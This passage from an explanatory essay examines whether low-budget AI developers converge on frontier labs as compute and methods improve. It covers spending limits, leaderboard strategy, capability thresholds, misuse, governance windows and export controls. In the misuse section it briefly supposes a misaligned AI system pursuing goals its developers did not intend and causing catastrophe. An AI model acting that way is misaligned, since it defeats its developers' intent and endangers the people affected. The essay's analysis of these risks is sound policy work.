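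Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, tested whether task length grows as a power of compute. They compared models of different sizes within Meta's Llama 3.1 family and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family, because the models in each family share a training method. A power law fitted well over about four orders of magnitude of compute, with some flattening among the largest models. They inferred many of the task lengths from benchmark scores and do not consider the evidence decisive. If the flattening continues, the frontier's lead in task length would grow more slowly than the table suggests.

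### Does everyone share the same progress?

The convergence model assumes that the small builder gets the full 2.8-fold annual gain from better methods. She gets less if some methods help mainly in large runs, as Gundlach and colleagues suggest in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. If her methods improve only 1.57-fold a year, the rate Patel and Han measured in their 20-dollar runs, while the frontier still gains 2.8-fold, the loss gap still closes, but much later. After ten years it is 0.19 instead of 0.08, and the ratio of losses is 150 instead of 61.

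Secret methods have a similar effect. Mertens and colleagues found a 50-fold fall in compute among major developers, to which company-specific advantages contributed about as much as shared progress. They conclude that technology may spread more slowly than people often assume. A small builder who never learns the companies' methods would benefit from only part of the improvement.

Fogelson and colleagues argue that neither problem changes the long-run result, because a bounded measure still converges as long as shared progress does not stop completely. This is mathematically correct, but it is little help to a builder who might wait 20 years instead of 10.

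### Beyond human text

The convergence model also assumes that both developers train on human text, and predicting human text takes a limited set of abilities. Reinforcement learning and synthetic data weaken this assumption. If a model trains on problems it creates and checks itself, the problems can keep getting harder, and the model can learn skills that no human text contains. Two developers' models may then learn different skills, rather than the same skills at different speeds. Gundlach and colleagues say they are uncertain whether their model applies in this case.

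They also point to games, where a player with exponentially growing compute can keep extending its lead over a rival by finding positions that the rival handles badly. That lead may stop growing once both approach perfect play, which programs can reach in Connect Four. Software engineering and scientific research have no known equivalent of perfect play, so a ceiling is harder to assume there.

### Spending cannot grow like this for long

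The assumption that frontier spending will keep growing 3.57-fold a year will fail first. At that rate, the ten-year table shows a single training run costing 580 billion dollars in year five, about four fifths of what the four biggest technology companies will spend on all their investments in 2026. By year ten, a run would cost roughly three times the world's annual economic output.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the compute cost of next-generation frontier training runs at $1 billion to $10 billion. It warns that companies may cut back sharply if revenue disappoints, which would end the fivefold annual growth in training compute.

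A halt in spending growth would change the gap in loss only slightly. If frontier spending stayed at a billion dollars from now on, the gap after ten years would be 0.07 instead of 0.08, because the frontier has little reducible loss left either way. Gundlach and colleagues also report that the gap changes little if spending stalls after five years. But a halt would stop the frontier's lead from growing on unbounded measures. The ratio of losses would stay at 8.5 instead of rising to 61, as would the frontier's lead in task length in the simple model above.

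A slowdown could also hurt the small builder. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, better methods come from experiments, which need compute. They treat the length of task a model can complete as a function of effective compute, and assume that the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency follows that of experimental compute. If compute grows half as fast (on a logarithmic scale), so does task length. Using OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028, they estimate that models will complete one-month tasks with a 50 per cent success rate in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. For an 80 per cent success rate, the delay is seven years.

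The convergence model assumes a 2.8-fold annual gain from methods regardless of what the large programmes spend. If that gain depended on their spending, halving the frontier's growth rate would cut it to 1.67-fold. The frontier would advance more slowly, but the small builder would have fewer discoveries to copy and would need 16 years instead of 10 to match today's billion-dollar run.

Whitfill and colleagues assume that experiments, rather than researchers, limit progress. This rules out a burst of progress from AI systems doing the research. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, however, predicts that such systems will speed up progress once models can handle tasks that take tens of hours. A burst could help either side, depending on who has the systems and whether the discoveries become public.

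How long the spending lasts depends partly on what customers value. If they mostly pay for work that can only be done so well, such as answering routine questions correctly, a developer who outspends its rivals gains only a temporary advantage, and investors have less reason to fund the next training run. If customers pay for AI to complete ever longer projects, larger training runs remain worth funding. Fogelson and colleagues therefore regard the revenue from AI systems as an exceptionally important measure of the systems' capabilities.

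### When only rank counts

Even if a small builder's score converges to the frontier's, she will lose any contest that always goes to the better system as long as a small gap remains. For example, if a government awards a contract to the highest-scoring model, she loses no matter when the contract is awarded, because her score is still slightly lower.

Most contests involve some luck. Suppose a small builder's system and a frontier system attempt the same tasks and fail independently, the small builder's on 8.5 per cent of tasks and the frontier system on 1 per cent. They tie on 91 per cent of tasks, either both succeeding or both failing, and the frontier system wins 90 per cent of the rest. After ten years on the path described earlier, they tie on 99 per cent of tasks, but the frontier system wins 98 per cent of the rest.

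Whether the position of someone who trains her own AI has improved depends on how useful it is to match a larger programme's results. Two translators who both deliver a correct text can both find customers. But an attacker who can try thousands of times needs only a few cases in which his system succeeds and the defender's fails, and the side with more compute increasingly wins those rare cases.

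Contestants can also choose where to compete. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) models developers who divide their investment among several capabilities to win as many comparisons as possible. In one example, two developers compete in two equally important fields, and each is four times as productive in a different one. If each invests only in its strong field, the outcome is stable, and each wins two thirds of the comparisons in that field and half overall.

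Data from LM Arena and OpenRouter are consistent with this. Developers improved most in categories where they lagged but kept distinct strengths. The top of the ranking became more crowded, and customers spread their use across more developers. However, the study concerns leading developers, and both developers in the example pay the same costs. A small builder could specialise too, but a company with a million times her budget can afford to invest in her field as well as its own.

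### When crossing a threshold is enough

For many uses, improvement beyond a certain level hardly matters. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) describes how a capability at that level spreads as training gets more efficient. The largest investor reaches it first, and further progress brings it within a medium budget and later a small one, which the paper calls the access effect. The same progress also improves what the largest investor can build, which the paper calls the performance effect. By the time others reach the original capability, the leader has capabilities they lack.

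At the convergence model's rates, someone with $1,000 to train a model from scratch must wait ten years for a capability that first appears today in a $1 billion run. For a capability that first appears five years from now, in a $580 billion run, the wait after it appears is almost 15 years. The lag therefore grows by 0.93 years for every year that frontier spending keeps growing at this rate, even as the gap in loss shrinks. The measured lag for people who download open-weight models is only months, so the longer delays apply to capabilities that no open-weight model offers.

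### Misuse and the concentration of power

Thresholds matter most for misuse. Fogelson and colleagues' examples include automating a phishing campaign, reliably reproducing a software vulnerability, and guiding a novice through key steps towards a biological or chemical weapon. If most of the harm becomes possible once a model can do such a task at all, the frontier's large lead is little reassurance, because many low-budget developers may eventually cross the same threshold.

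Other harms depend on performance that has no upper limit or is relative to an opponent's, including how many targets an attacker can reach, how fast, and whether he can adapt when defenders respond. A better-funded defender may keep an advantage here, though defence and attack can require different skills. Mertens and colleagues likewise expect cheaper models to increase the risk of misuse, but not necessarily with the most advanced capabilities.

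Gundlach and colleagues see the years before a capability spreads as a "governance window". While only a few organisations have the capability, regulators can target them, and those organisations can develop safety procedures before everyone else has similar models. A careful developer that invests heavily would get more time for this work. But a few groups can also accumulate power and influence in that time. Once the capability has spread, limits on training compute may no longer be enough, and governments might have to regulate data, algorithms or research breakthroughs instead.

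If the gap closes, both power and the ability to cause harm are likely to spread to individuals. Safety would then depend on many capable models. Fogelson and colleagues point out that if one misaligned system (one that pursues goals its developers did not intend) can cause a catastrophe, the worst model matters more than the average one.

Fogelson and colleagues expect the owners of compute to entrench their position where performance has no ceiling and people value the extra performance. Those owners could set the terms on which everyone else uses the best systems, forbid uses that are harmful or merely inconvenient to them, and keep much of the profit. The researchers expect a mixture, with some sectors concentrated and others open to many developers.

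Restrictions on chip exports would also have mixed results. They can preserve a lead in unbounded capabilities while they are in force, but they only delay a rival's access to a capability with a fixed threshold. At the convergence model's rates, a country with a fixed budget and a tenth of the compute that a capability first required would reach that capability after 1.7 years. If chips got cheaper but methods did not improve, it would need almost seven years.
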